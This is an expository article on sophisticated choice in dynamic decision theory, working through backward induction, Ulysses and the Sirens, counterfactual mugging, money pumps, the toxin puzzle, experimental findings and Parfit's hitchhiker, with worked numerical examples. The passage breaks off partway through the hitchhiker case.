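# Sophisticated choice, and why it does not pay a counterfactual mugger

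## Decisions spread over time

Sophisticated choice is a theory of how to make a decision when others will follow. An agent who uses it first predicts what she will do at each later point, then picks the best course of action consistent with those predictions. Economists and philosophers developed it within decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, to deal with the way people often make plans and then do something else without having learned anything surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a person who always means to save for her retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers to spend the money on a small indulgence. Each purchase makes sense to her when she makes it, but together they leave her worse off.

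### Trees, plans and expected utility

Decision theorists draw problems of this kind as trees. A tree has choice points, usually drawn as squares, where the agent selects an option, and chance points, usually drawn as circles, where something outside her control determines what happens next. The branches end in outcomes. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, defines a plan as a complete specification of the agent's later choices, covering everything that could happen at the chance points.

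Suppose someone is deciding tonight whether to buy a ticket for an open-air concert tomorrow. If she buys one, she will see a weather forecast in the morning, fair or foul, and then go or stay at home. "Buy the ticket, go if the forecast is fair, stay at home if it is foul" is a plan, but "Buy the ticket" alone is only the start of a plan because it leaves open what she will do in the morning.

To compare plans she needs numbers. A utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent. To find the expected utility of an option or a plan, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

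EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful, and gambles are the usual way to measure them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

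For the concert, let staying without a ticket have utility 0, a dry concert 10, a wet one −10, and a ticket wasted at home −2. Let rain and dry weather be equally likely. The forecast matters because she will update on it, which means revising her probabilities in the light of what she observes. The standard rule for doing so, conditionalisation, gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after an observation E:

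P_new(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

If the forecast is right four times in five, whatever the weather, then a dry day with a fair forecast has probability 0.4 and a fair forecast has probability 0.5. Once she has seen a fair forecast, her probability for a dry day is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and going is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. After a foul forecast, going is worth −6, so staying at home is better, at −2. Tonight, the plan of buying the ticket and going only on a fair forecast is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. Not buying is worth 0, and so is buying and going whatever the forecast.

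In this case, whatever happens in the morning, the choice that then looks best to her is the one she planned. This is partly because of how she updates her probabilities. Brian Skyrms argued in 1993, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an expected-utility maximiser who looks ahead but plans to revise her probabilities by a different rule will choose a sure loss in certain specially contrived sequences of decisions.

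Expected utility is a static choice rule, which means that it ranks the options at a single choice point. A theory of dynamic choice covers how choices at different points fit together, especially what an agent may assume now about her own later choices. Someone can accept a static rule without having settled on a theory of dynamic choice.

Two static rules will matter later. Evidential expected utility weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the option, so an option can score well because taking it is evidence of something good, even something she cannot affect. If people with healthy hearts are more likely to take the stairs, then taking the stairs scores well on this measure, even if it does nothing for the heart. Causal expected utility weights each outcome by how likely the option is to bring it about, holding fixed the agent's beliefs about everything she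 cannot influence, so taking the stairs does not score higher for being evidence that her heart was already healthy.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

The standard example of a plan that the planner would later abandon is the voyage of Ulysses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a tree with two choice points. Ulysses must sail past the Sirens' island to get home to Ithaca. At the first choice point, he can have the crew tie him to the mast or sail unrestrained. If they tie him, he reaches home with some humiliation and has no more choices to make. If he sails unrestrained, he reaches the second choice point, where he can continue home or stay on the island for good. Before setting out, he would most like to hear the song and sail home freely, then to get home tied to the mast, and least of all to stay with the Sirens. He also knows that once he hears the song, he will want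 to stay.

A naive chooser treats every path through the decision tree as open and sets off along whichever now looks best. Naive Ulysses gives the crew no order because he intends to listen and then sail on. He hears the song, wants to stay, and stays, which is the outcome he ranked last. His ranking was sound, but he had every reason to expect that he would abandon the course he ranked first.

A sophisticated chooser starts from the later choice and reasons back to the earlier one. Ulysses predicts that he will want to stay once he reaches the island, so he rules out sailing past untied. His remaining options are being tied to the mast and staying with the Sirens, and he chooses the mast. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, points out that sophisticated choice needs no special principle, because an agent who always chooses what she most prefers at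 the time, and is certain how she will choose later, already chooses this way. Some philosophers still do not consider Ulysses a model of rationality, because he does worse over the whole voyage than he would have by sailing past untied, which was physically possible and which he preferred.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even where a fresh evaluation would favour departing from it. Resolute Ulysses would sail unrestrained, hear the song and hold his course, and so get the outcome he ranked first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if he prefers, all things considered, to stay at the island, it is hard to see what choosing to leave could amount to. If he cares about keeping his resolutions, the description of the outcomes should include that concern. He then prefers to sail on, and no separate theory is needed to explain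 why. The same entry also questions whether Ulysses is a fair test, since the song transforms his attitudes and the defenders of resolute choice mostly had other cases in mind.

### Where the three approaches come from

The first two approaches come from economics. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can reconsider her plan along the way. She gives less weight to more distant satisfactions. Strotz showed that she will confirm her original plan at every later date only if she discounts for distance in time at a constant rate.

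An agent who discounts at a constant rate does not change her preference between two dated rewards just because time passes. Suppose a reward of 6 is due on day 10 and a reward of 10 on day 12. If she discounts by 20 per cent a day, the two extra days always multiply the later reward by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the values stay in the ratio 6.4 to 6 and she keeps preferring to wait. Suppose instead that she divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0 she prefers the later reward, which is worth 10/13 to her against 6/11 for the earlier one, but on day 10 she prefers the earlier reward, which is now worth 6 against 10/3. Her preference has reversed although she has learned nothing new.

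Strotz describes two remedies for a consumer who sees such a reversal coming. She can precommit, by closing off later options or by arranging a penalty for her future self. Strotz himself took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, even though this meant forgoing interest. If she cannot precommit, she can use what he called consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan she will not follow through and choosing the best of the rest. His article opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks his crew to bind him, although Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits the political theorist Jon Elster with identifying that predicament as the archetype.

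The economist Peter Hammond, who in 1976 extended the discussion from consumption to decision trees in general, gave consistent planning the name "sophisticated choice". In his example, as Lotito recounts it, a person is considering an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and then stop; never starting comes second and addiction last. Once she has started, however, she will prefer to continue. The naive chooser starts and becomes an addict, while the sophisticated chooser never starts. Lotito adds that a resolute chooser would start and then stop as planned. That would be difficult for someone whose addiction consists in preferring not to stop.

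The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which questions the usual foundations of the theory of rational choice. In the chapter *Connections*, he presents it as a remedy for agents whose way of evaluating gambles does not fit expected utility. Such agents can come to reject their own plans although their tastes never change. The cases come from the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, which Lotito lays out in two stages. With probability 0.89 the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.11 she reaches a choice point, where she can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Viewed from the start, planning to gamble gives her a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and planning to take the sure money gives her an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most people prefer the first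 prospect. But someone with that preference may well prefer the certain million once she reaches the choice point.

An agent who maximises expected utility cannot get into this position. Viewed from the start, the two plans differ only in what she gets on the branch with probability 0.11, so moving to the choice point multiplies the difference in their expected utility by a positive constant and doesn't change which plan she prefers. Hammond built a general argument on this feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation can plan on following whichever path through a decision tree looks best at the outset. Critics, including McClennen, object that the argument assumes the agent is sophisticated.

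### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) described a case in which an agent departs from her earlier plans even though she has steady tastes, maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way. A predictor whom the agent knows to be honest and accurate tosses a fair coin. After tails, the predictor asks her for $100 and offers nothing in return. After heads, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 after tails.

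With dollars standing in for utility, the plan to pay after tails is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

before the toss, and the plan to refuse is worth $0. Now let the coin land tails. The agent updates, her probability for heads drops to zero, and all that paying can do for her is cost her $100. In Nesov's version she hears of the arrangement only at this point, so she has had no opportunity to tie her own hands. No song has altered what she wants, and she evaluates gambles just as expected utility requires. The conflict comes from the predictor, who makes the payment on one branch of the tree depend on what she would do on the other.

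Before the toss, a sophisticated agent foresees that she would refuse to pay after tails, so she rules out the plan to pay, as Ulysses ruled out sailing past the Sirens unbound. She plans to refuse, and after tails she does. Her actions match her plan, as Strotz and Hammond wanted from the theory. But she has rejected a plan with an expected value of $4,950 for one worth nothing, and the only obstacle to the better plan was her own later choice.

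## How sophisticated choice plans

A sophisticated agent predicts her own later choices by backward induction, which means solving a decision tree from its last choices to its first.

### Working back from the end

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Find the last choice points in the tree, the ones after which the agent has nothing left to decide.
2. At each of them, apply her static choice rule with the beliefs and preferences she will have when she gets there. The result is a prediction of what she will choose.
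3. Delete the options she will not choose, and replace the choice point with whatever the predicted option leads to. This may be an outcome, or a gamble if chance still has a part to play.
4. Some earlier choice points are now the last ones. Treat them in the same way, and carry on until only the present choice remains. She makes that one with the beliefs and preferences she has now.

In the concert example, the last choices come after the forecast, and she predicts that she will go if it is fair and stay home if it is foul. Buying a ticket therefore amounts to a gamble with equal chances of 6 and −2, and she prefers that gamble to not buying.

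Let c(n) be the option the agent would choose on reaching choice point n. A plan is feasible if it prescribes c(n) at every later choice point n that it could take her to. The concert-goer has five plans, since she can decline to buy, or buy and respond to the forecast in any of four ways. Only two are feasible: not buying, or buying and then going only if the forecast is fair. If no later options tie, each option open to her now belongs to exactly one feasible plan, so picking the best option is the same as picking the best feasible plan.

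Working backwards is also less work. Someone who will see one of ten possible forecasts, and can go or stay after each, has 1,024 possible plans, but she needs only ten comparisons to find out what she will do. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, doubt that most people could compare every strategy in a large problem. They add that backward induction is demanding too, because the agent has to imagine herself at the final choice before she can settle the first.

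### One episode, two or none

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma describes an agent who likes to watch television during her coffee break. Before the break, she most wants to watch one episode and then go back to work. Watching nothing would be boring, but watching two episodes would keep her from getting her work done, which is worse. But once she has seen the first episode, she wants to see another. Thoma gives only the rankings, and the following numbers fit them.

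| | No episodes | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to her before the break | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Value to her after the first episode | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The naive agent sees in the top row that watching one episode is worth the most, so she starts watching. When the episode ends, watching another is worth 12 to her and stopping is worth 10, so she watches another. She ends up watching two episodes, an outcome that was worth nothing to her when she sat down.

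The sophisticated agent begins with the choice she would face after the first episode. She would continue watching then, because she would value continuing at 12 and stopping at 10. She therefore deletes the option of stopping and replaces the choice point with the outcome "two episodes". Before the break, her only feasible plans are to watch no episodes, which is worth 5 to her, or two, which is worth 0, so she leaves the television off.

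She has to carry back the outcome rather than the number her later self attaches to it. Textbook backward induction replaces a choice point with its highest expected utility, which is harmless when the agent's valuations stay the same. Here it would put 12 at the end of the first branch, and she would start watching because 12 is more than 5. But 12 is what two episodes will be worth to her later, and her present choice depends on what they are worth to her now.

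The resolute agent watches one episode and stops. She gets the outcome worth 10 in the top row, but she has to pass up a second episode when she would rather watch it.

The agent prefers one episode to none both before the break and after the first episode (10 against 5 each time). Thoma adds that after a second episode the agent would return to her original ranking, so she would prefer one to none then too. The sophisticated agent's outcome, no episodes, is the only one of the three that another outcome beats at every time. The naive agent's two episodes are at least what she most wants when she chooses them. Thoma compares skipping the first episode to paying for a binding act when the agent could have had the same protection for free, had she been able to resist the second episode.

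In the sophisticated agent's defence, her choice before the break could not by itself get her one episode. Her later self would make the other half of the decision, and she took the better of the options that self would leave her. The complaint is about the combined outcome of her choices, each of which is best by the preferences she has when she makes it.

### A game between selves

Game theorists often study two people whose separate choices leave both worse off, and economists often treat a single person with changing preferences in the same way. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, quote a model of saving by Harris and Laibson in which an individual is "a sequence of autonomous temporal selves". Each self makes the choices at its own time and ranks the outcomes in its own way.

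In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing hers while the others keep theirs. A strategy covers every choice the player might have to make, including those that never arise. The game theorist Reinhard Selten added a further requirement, called subgame perfection. As Huntley and Troffaes (2011) explain in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are also in equilibrium within every subgame, which is a part of the game that is a game in its own right.

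The coffee break has two players, an earlier self who decides whether to start watching and a later self who decides whether to go on. If the later self would go on, the earlier self does best not to start, so "don't start" and "go on" form an equilibrium. It is the only one, because if the later self would stop, the earlier self would want to start, and once she has started, the later self would rather go on.

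A small change to the example shows what Selten's requirement adds. Suppose a second episode would lower the total value from 10 to 8, so the later self would prefer to stop after one. "Don't start" and "go on" still form an equilibrium, because the earlier self has no reason to start if the later self would go on, and the later self loses nothing by a strategy she never has to use. But in the subgame that begins after the first episode, going on gives her 8 when she could have 10, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Someone who kept the television off would be acting on a false belief about what she would do later. If she reasons by backward induction, she sees that she would stop after one episode, so she watches it. In any finite tree where no self is ever indifferent, backward induction selects the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between selves.

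An equilibrium of this kind can be bad for everyone in it. Thoma recalls David Hume's two farmers, whose crops ripen at different times. Both would gain from helping each other with the harvest, but the farmer whose crop ripens first will have no reason to return the favour once his own is in. The other foresees this and does not help him, so they both harvest alone. Unlike the television watcher's preferences, the farmers' do not change, but backward induction blocks the better outcome in the same way.

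Huntley and Troffaes apply Selten's idea to a single agent and call it "subtree perfectness". In their example, someone first chooses between having scones and moving on to a choice between cake and ice cream. If she solves the whole problem by refusing the scones and then taking ice cream, she should also take ice cream when offered only the second choice. Sophisticated choice meets this condition because it solves the later part of the tree first and keeps that answer. The resolute television watcher violates it because she would keep watching if the choice after the first episode were the whole problem, but stops when that choice is part of her plan.

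### Ties between later options

Suppose that after the first episode the agent is indifferent between stopping and going on, with each worth 10 to her. Her static rule no longer predicts which she will choose. But the choice matters to her before the break, when she values stopping at 10 and going on at 0. The game between her selves now has two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one she watches a single episode, and in the other she watches none, because she would go on to a second if she watched the first.

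Ties cause this trouble only when the agent's earlier and later selves value the outcomes differently. If an expected-utility maximiser has stable preferences and updates in the standard way, options that tie later are also worth the same to her now, so it doesn't matter to her which one she later chooses.

Where the selves do differ, she might break ties in favour of the original plan. Her later self has nothing against stopping, so she can count the plan to watch one episode as feasible. This is a modest addition to the theory, because it lets an earlier plan influence a later choice, though only when her later self is indifferent. Alternatively, she can treat the later choice as a chance event. If she thinks she would stop with probability q, starting is worth 10q to her, and she starts only if q is greater than 1/2. She then needs some basis for q, such as her record in past coffee breaks.

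Huntley and Troffaes allow for choice rules that leave an agent with several options and no way to decide between them, so a solution can keep all of these options at each choice point. They use an abstract tree to show that the agent may then follow a plan she did not judge optimal. Suppose she will choose tea or coffee after a coin toss, and she finds two plans optimal: tea after heads and coffee after tails, or the reverse. Keeping every option that belongs to an optimal plan leaves both drinks available on both branches, so she could end up choosing tea either way, which was not one of her optimal plans. Expected-utility maximisers avoid this problem because, if both plans are optimal, the two drinks must tie on each branch, and all combinations are equally good.

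### Choice rules that depend on the menu

An agent's static rule may rank two options differently depending on what else is available. The standard example is minimax regret, a rule for people who have no probabilities to work with. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, define the regret of an option in a given state of the world as the difference between its utility and the highest utility that any option on the menu has in that state:

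regret of f in state s = (best utility available in s) − (utility of f in s)

The rule is to find each option's largest regret across the states and choose the option for which it is smallest.

Suppose a market trader has no idea whether Wednesday will be hot or cold. She can order ice cream on Monday. If she doesn't, she will choose between lemonade and soup on Tuesday, still with no idea what Wednesday's weather will be.

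| | Hot day | Cold day | Largest regret, ice cream on the menu | Largest regret, ice cream off the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 12 | −6 | 10 | n/a |
| Lemonade | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Soup | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

On Monday lemonade has the smallest maximum regret, so her best plan is to skip the ice cream and sell lemonade. By Tuesday ice cream is no longer available, so she would regret selling soup less on a hot day, and soup now has a smaller maximum regret than lemonade. She drops her plan even though she has learned nothing and her tastes are the same. To use backward induction on Monday, she has to know which menu she will use to measure regret on Tuesday.

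The obvious approach is to measure regret on Tuesday against the options still open to her then. She then predicts that she will choose soup, so on Monday she compares soup with ice cream. Their largest regrets are 9 and 10 respectively, so she doesn't order the ice cream and sells soup. She could instead keep ice cream in the comparison after the chance to order it has gone. She then sticks to lemonade, but her choice on Tuesday depends on an option she gave up on Monday, so she can no longer solve the end of the tree by itself.

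For prediction, this is a question of fact. If the trader will still be thinking about ice cream on Tuesday, she should predict lemonade, and if she will have stopped thinking about it, she should predict soup. The procedure can work with either answer, but it gives no way to decide which menu she ought to use.

Many decision theorists would instead blame the rule. As Halpern and Leung note, the menu no longer matters once the agent has a single set of probabilities and minimises expected regret. The expected regret of an option is the expected value of the best available utility minus the option's own expected utility. The first term is the same for every option, so ranking options by expected regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. Huntley and Troffaes reach a related result without assuming probabilities. Provided the agent's choices do not influence the uncertain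 events, a choice rule can be subtree perfect only if it puts all the options in one complete order, with ties allowed, which minimax regret does not do.

Preferences can depend on the menu in another way. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C when she compares them two at a time. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, calls such a cycle benign if she could still make a reasonable choice from all three together. But a sequence of offers may never let her choose from all three, because each offer is only to swap what she has for one other option.

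### Choice points that only a mistake could reach

A money pump is a sequence of offers designed to exploit the cycle in the agent's preferences. Suppose she starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging a dollar each time. Each fee is too small to change her preferences, so she accepts every offer and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer.

If she knows which offers are coming and works backwards, she avoids ending up with A less $3. She would accept the third offer, since she prefers A less $3 to C less $2. The second offer is therefore a choice between B less $1 and A less $3, and she would refuse it, which ends the trading. Accepting the first offer gets her B less $1, which she prefers to A, so she makes that one swap and stops.

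She never reaches the third offer, because she would first have to accept the second, which by backward induction she should refuse. In longer trees this creates a problem that Rabinowicz traces to several economists and philosophers, among them Ken Binmore and Philip Reny. Backward induction assumes that at every choice point, the agent would expect to choose rationally from then on. But if she could only have reached some point by choosing irrationally, she would have evidence there that she doesn't choose as backward induction prescribes, and little reason to expect to start doing so then. Yet her decision at the beginning depends in part on predicting that she would choose rationally at that point.

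Rabinowicz points out that the problem does not affect the short pump. Only the last choice point there comes after a mistake, and the best choice at that point does not depend on any prediction about later choices. The same is true of Ulysses at the island and of the television watcher after her first episode. For longer trees, he suggests that an agent firmly convinced of her own rationality could treat a few wrong turns as isolated slips. This is plausible for one or two slips but much less so for twenty in a row, and Rabinowicz claims it only for problems that are not too long.

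The agent could also treat her mistakes as evidence about herself. The second step of the procedure uses the beliefs she will have at each choice point, and these can include beliefs about how reliable she is. Her predictions may then differ from those of standard backward induction, although she still predicts her later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. She also needs an account of what she would learn about herself from each mistake, which the standard procedure does not require.

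Rabinowicz then changes one detail of the pump and finds that foresight no longer protects her. A trader who meets with a refusal now repeats the same offer at the next stage. There are still three stages, so what she ends up with depends only on how many swaps she makes:

- no swaps: A
- one swap: B less $1
- two swaps: C less $2
- three swaps: A less $3

At the last stage she will accept whatever swap she is offered, because each swap gives her something she prefers. At the second stage she knows this, so accepting means making one more swap in total than refusing would, and she prefers the result. The same reasoning applies at the first stage, where refusing would leave her with C less $2 and accepting leads to A less $3, which she prefers. She foresees every step, and still accepts all three offers and pays three dollars to get back to where she started.

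The worry about unreached points does arise in this version. If she refused the first offer, contrary to backward induction, she would still have to predict that she would accept the last one. But refusing would be a single mistake, which Rabinowicz's reply covers.

Unlike the television watcher, who could blame her result on a change of preference, this agent has the same preferences throughout. She prefers A to A less $3, yet she ends up with A less $3. Backward induction guarantees that her choices match her predictions, but not that she avoids a loss she can foresee. Rabinowicz does not take this loss as proof that cyclical preferences are irrational, because a person may have good grounds for them even though they expose her to exploitation.

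### How people plan in experiments

Hey and Lotito ran an experiment with 50 students at the University of York, published in 2009, to test which of the three approaches people use. The experiment relies on the fact that people who do not maximise expected utility can come to reject their own plans, as in the Allais paradox.

One of their trees opens with a choice between a gamble and going on. The gamble pays £31 with probability 0.25 and £1 otherwise. Someone who goes on gets nothing with probability 0.75 and reaches a second choice with probability 0.25. There she can take either £30 for certain or a 0.8 chance of £50.

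At the start, planning to take the £30 gives her a 25 per cent chance of £30, which is clearly worse than the opening gamble. Planning to try for the £50 gives her a 20 per cent chance of £50, and she may well like that best. But if she reaches the second choice, she may prefer the certain £30. With these preferences, a naive subject goes on and then takes the £30, while a resolute subject goes on and tries for the £50. A sophisticated subject foresees that she would take the £30, so she chooses the opening gamble.

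The other trees rearranged the same prospects, for instance by making the subject choose once and for all at the outset. Three sets of prizes and probabilities made 12 trees in all, with prizes of up to £150. Hey and Lotito recorded each subject's choices in every tree and her bid for the chance to play it, since the three approaches imply different values for the same tree. Subjects bid in groups of five. For one tree drawn at random, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and received whatever her choices had won, so each subject had a reason to bid what the tree was worth to her. Subjects had 15 minutes for each set of four trees and could practise as often as they liked.

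Hey and Lotito report that experimental subjects who face the same question twice change their answer about 25 to 35 per cent of the time. To allow for this, Hey and Lotito fitted a model of risk preferences with random error to all 24 observations for each subject, and asked which approach made the data most likely.

| Subjects | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
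| The 28 who probably did not maximise expected utility | 15 | 12 | 1 |

The second row is more informative, because the three approaches coincide for anyone who maximises expected utility. Hey and Lotito had expected resolute choice to be difficult and were surprised to find so much of it. They suspect that the long preparation time helped subjects work out a strategy in advance and stick to it.

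Later experiments found a different mix. Hey and Panaccione asked 71 subjects in Rome to divide €40 between two chance outcomes, and then to divide the amount they had put on the winning outcome between two more. Each subject did this 27 times with different probabilities. The best-fitting approach was resolute for 39 of them (55 per cent) and sophisticated for 16 (23 per cent). The other 16 were either naive or myopic (treating the first decision as if it were the last). For 35 of the 71, however, no approach fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5 per cent level. The published version, *Dynamic decision making* (Hey and Panaccione 2011), also describes most subjects as resolute. More recently, Caferra, Hey and colleagues adapted the design in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* so that subjects had to estimate the probabilities from a display of changing coloured squares.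 They too concluded that a significant proportion of subjects were dynamically consistent, whether as resolute choosers, sophisticated choosers or expected-utility maximisers.

The share of naive subjects fell from half in York to a small minority in Rome, so the results reflect the tasks as much as people in general. A subject counts as resolute if her choices match what looked best from the start and the experimenters infer from the fitted model that she would have preferred something else at the later choice. But she may have felt no such conflict. If she still had the whole tree in mind at the second choice, she may have preferred to try for the £50.

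None of this can show that sophisticated choice is wrong as an account of how people ought to choose, since people may plan badly. Hey and Panaccione go further, saying that normative analysis "seems impossible" for people whose preferences shift, because nobody can say which preferences are the true ones. A defender of sophisticated choice can reply that the theory uses whatever preferences the agent has at each choice point and leaves open which of them best reflect her interests.

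The experiments do affect what a sophisticated agent should predict about her own choices. A plan is feasible if she would in fact carry it out, and she judges this by assuming that she will follow her preferences at every later point. If 20 of the 50 students in York really did stick to plans they no longer preferred, that assumption would have led them to predict their own choices wrongly. A student who knew that she would try for the £50 should have counted the plan as feasible, and under sophisticated choice she should then have adopted it.

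## Resolutions, binding acts and what a sophisticated agent will accept

A sophisticated agent adopts a plan only if she expects to carry it out, so she has an interest in anything she can do now that would change her later choices. Sophisticated choice treats signing a contract very differently from simply making up one's mind, although people call both "committing themselves".

### Two notions of binding

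Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two ways of understanding an agent who can bind herself. On the first, she has her ordinary options plus a binding act for each course of action she might pursue, and performing that act leads to the same outcome as the course would have. In a decision tree, a binding act goes straight to the end of a path. Meacham also allows for partial binding acts, which settle what she will do in certain situations and leave her other choices open. On the second understanding, she has the same options as anyone else but more willpower, so she carries out whatever she plans.

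Meacham argues that willpower of this kind makes no difference to an agent who always follows standard decision theory, which tells her to maximise expected utility at each choice point. If her plan always has her do so, she would have carried it out anyway. If it requires her at some point to take an option with lower expected utility, she cannot carry it out without departing from the theory. Extra acts do make a difference to her, because the theory can recommend performing one.

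A resolution is a decision about a later choice that leaves the later options and payoffs unchanged. A sophisticated agent predicts that choice by applying her static rule to the options and payoffs she will face, so a resolution doesn't change her prediction unless it changes how she will value them. A binding act can change the prediction because it removes one of the options or changes its payoff.

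Some people seem to have iron wills. Meacham notes that one could model such a person as choosing an act that leads directly to the outcome of her plan, which would make her willpower a binding act. If a sophisticated agent knows that her resolutions work, as the resolute students in York might have known, she should count the plans they support as feasible.

### A timer for the television

Before her coffee break, the television watcher from the previous section valued watching one episode at 10, none at 5 and two at 0. She left the set off because if she had watched one episode, she would have gone on to a second. Suppose she can now buy a timer, which nobody can override, that switches the set off after one episode. The fee is f, in the same units as her values.

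With the timer, she has no choice to make after the first episode, so switching on the television gets her one episode, worth 10 − f. Without it, she would watch nothing, which is worth 5. She buys the timer if

10 − f > 5, which means f < 5.

The naive agent plans to watch one episode and stop, which she values at 10 and thinks she can do for free. She therefore sees no need for the timer, declines it at any price and watches two episodes. The resolute agent declines it for the same reason but stops after one. If the fee is 2, the agents end up as follows.

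| | Buys the timer? | Episodes watched | Value before the break, less any fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Two | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | One | 8 |
| Resolute | No | One | 10 |

The sophisticated agent has to use a timer to stop after one episode, which the resolute agent can do without one. McClennen, in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, calls precommitment second best, partly because it uses up scarce resources. He is writing about people who would all gain by following common rules, but the point also applies to one person and her television. The sophisticated agent can reply that watching one episode without the timer was never an option for her.

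A timer she could override might still work if overriding it carried a large enough penalty. After the first episode, she would value going on at 12 and stopping at 10, so any penalty above 2 would stop her, and she would never incur it. If the penalty were only 1, she would override the timer, because 12 − 1 is more than 10. She foresees this before the break, so she won't buy that timer at any price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar device for a person who never manages to save for retirement. Her employer's scheme pays part of her salary into a pension fund, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. She can still get at the money, but these conditions may be enough to stop her wanting to spend it on small indulgences.

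How much a binding act is worth to her also depends on how well her resolutions work. Suppose her record shows that when she resolves to stop after one episode, she does so with probability r. Without the timer, starting to watch is worth 10r, and her best option is worth the larger of 5 and 10r. If r is 0.8, the timer can add at most 2, so she will pay no more than 2 for it. If r is 1, she has no use for it. But if she always does what she prefers at the time, and resolving doesn't change what she prefers, r is 0 and she will pay anything below 5.

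### The toxin puzzle

The television watcher needs a timer because her preferences change. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes someone whose preferences stay the same but who would be paid for having a resolution. A billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she does. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account before the afternoon, and she is free to change her mind.

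Someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink, so her first plan, to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight, fails.

Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. In the afternoon, she will face one of these two situations:

| | If she drinks | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The million is in her account | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The million is not in her account | −$10,000 | $0 |

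A sophisticated agent works backwards and predicts that she will not drink the toxin, because not drinking leaves her $10,000 better off whichever situation she is in. She would gladly drink it for the million, since forming the intention and carrying it out is worth $990,000, but that plan is not feasible.

She may not be able to make the resolution. The television watcher could resolve to stop after one episode, even though resolving did her little good. Kavka holds that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If she sees no reason to drink and a good reason not to, she cannot intend to drink, just as she cannot believe something because she would like to. On this view she gets nothing, because the scanner detects no intention.

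A binding act would solve her problem if the billionaire's contract allowed one. In Kavka's story, her son suggests a legal agreement to give everything she owns, including the million, to her least favourite political party if she does not drink. In the afternoon, she would have to choose between a day's illness and losing all her money. She would drink, and because she knows this tonight, she could sincerely intend to. She would pay any fee below $990,000 for the agreement. But the contract rules out external incentives and tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the facts.

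Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) imagines a cruder device. The agent spends the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth, and a time lock releases the toxin in the morning. Gauthier recognises that the billionaire might see this as a way to avoid having any intention. The legal agreement doesn't raise that doubt, because the agent would still have to choose to drink and would have a reason to.

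In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek thinks that a naive chooser might plan to drink the toxin, but that the billionaire would not believe her and only a resolute chooser would be believable. But Kavka's scanner detects only what a chooser intends at midnight. A naive chooser who sincerely planned to drink, without asking whether she would follow through, could collect the million and then leave the toxin alone. She would do better than the resolute chooser, who drinks it and is ill for a day.

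### Parfit's hitchhiker

In another well-known case, what the agent gets depends on what she will do later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger. She promises him a large reward for taking her home, but she can't pay until they get there. She is "transparent", meaning that she can't lie convincingly, and she knows that she never does what she believes will be worse for her. Once she is home, paying will be worse for her. She knows that she would break her promise, and the driver can tell, so he leaves her in the desert.

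A simpler version dispenses with her blushes and tone of voice. The driver can predict whether she will pay, and he rescues only people who will. Let the reward be $1,000, and suppose a night in the desert is as bad for her as losing $10,000. The possible outcomes are:

- he takes her home and she pays: −$1,000
- he takes her home and she doesn't pay: $0
- he leaves her in the desert: −$10,000

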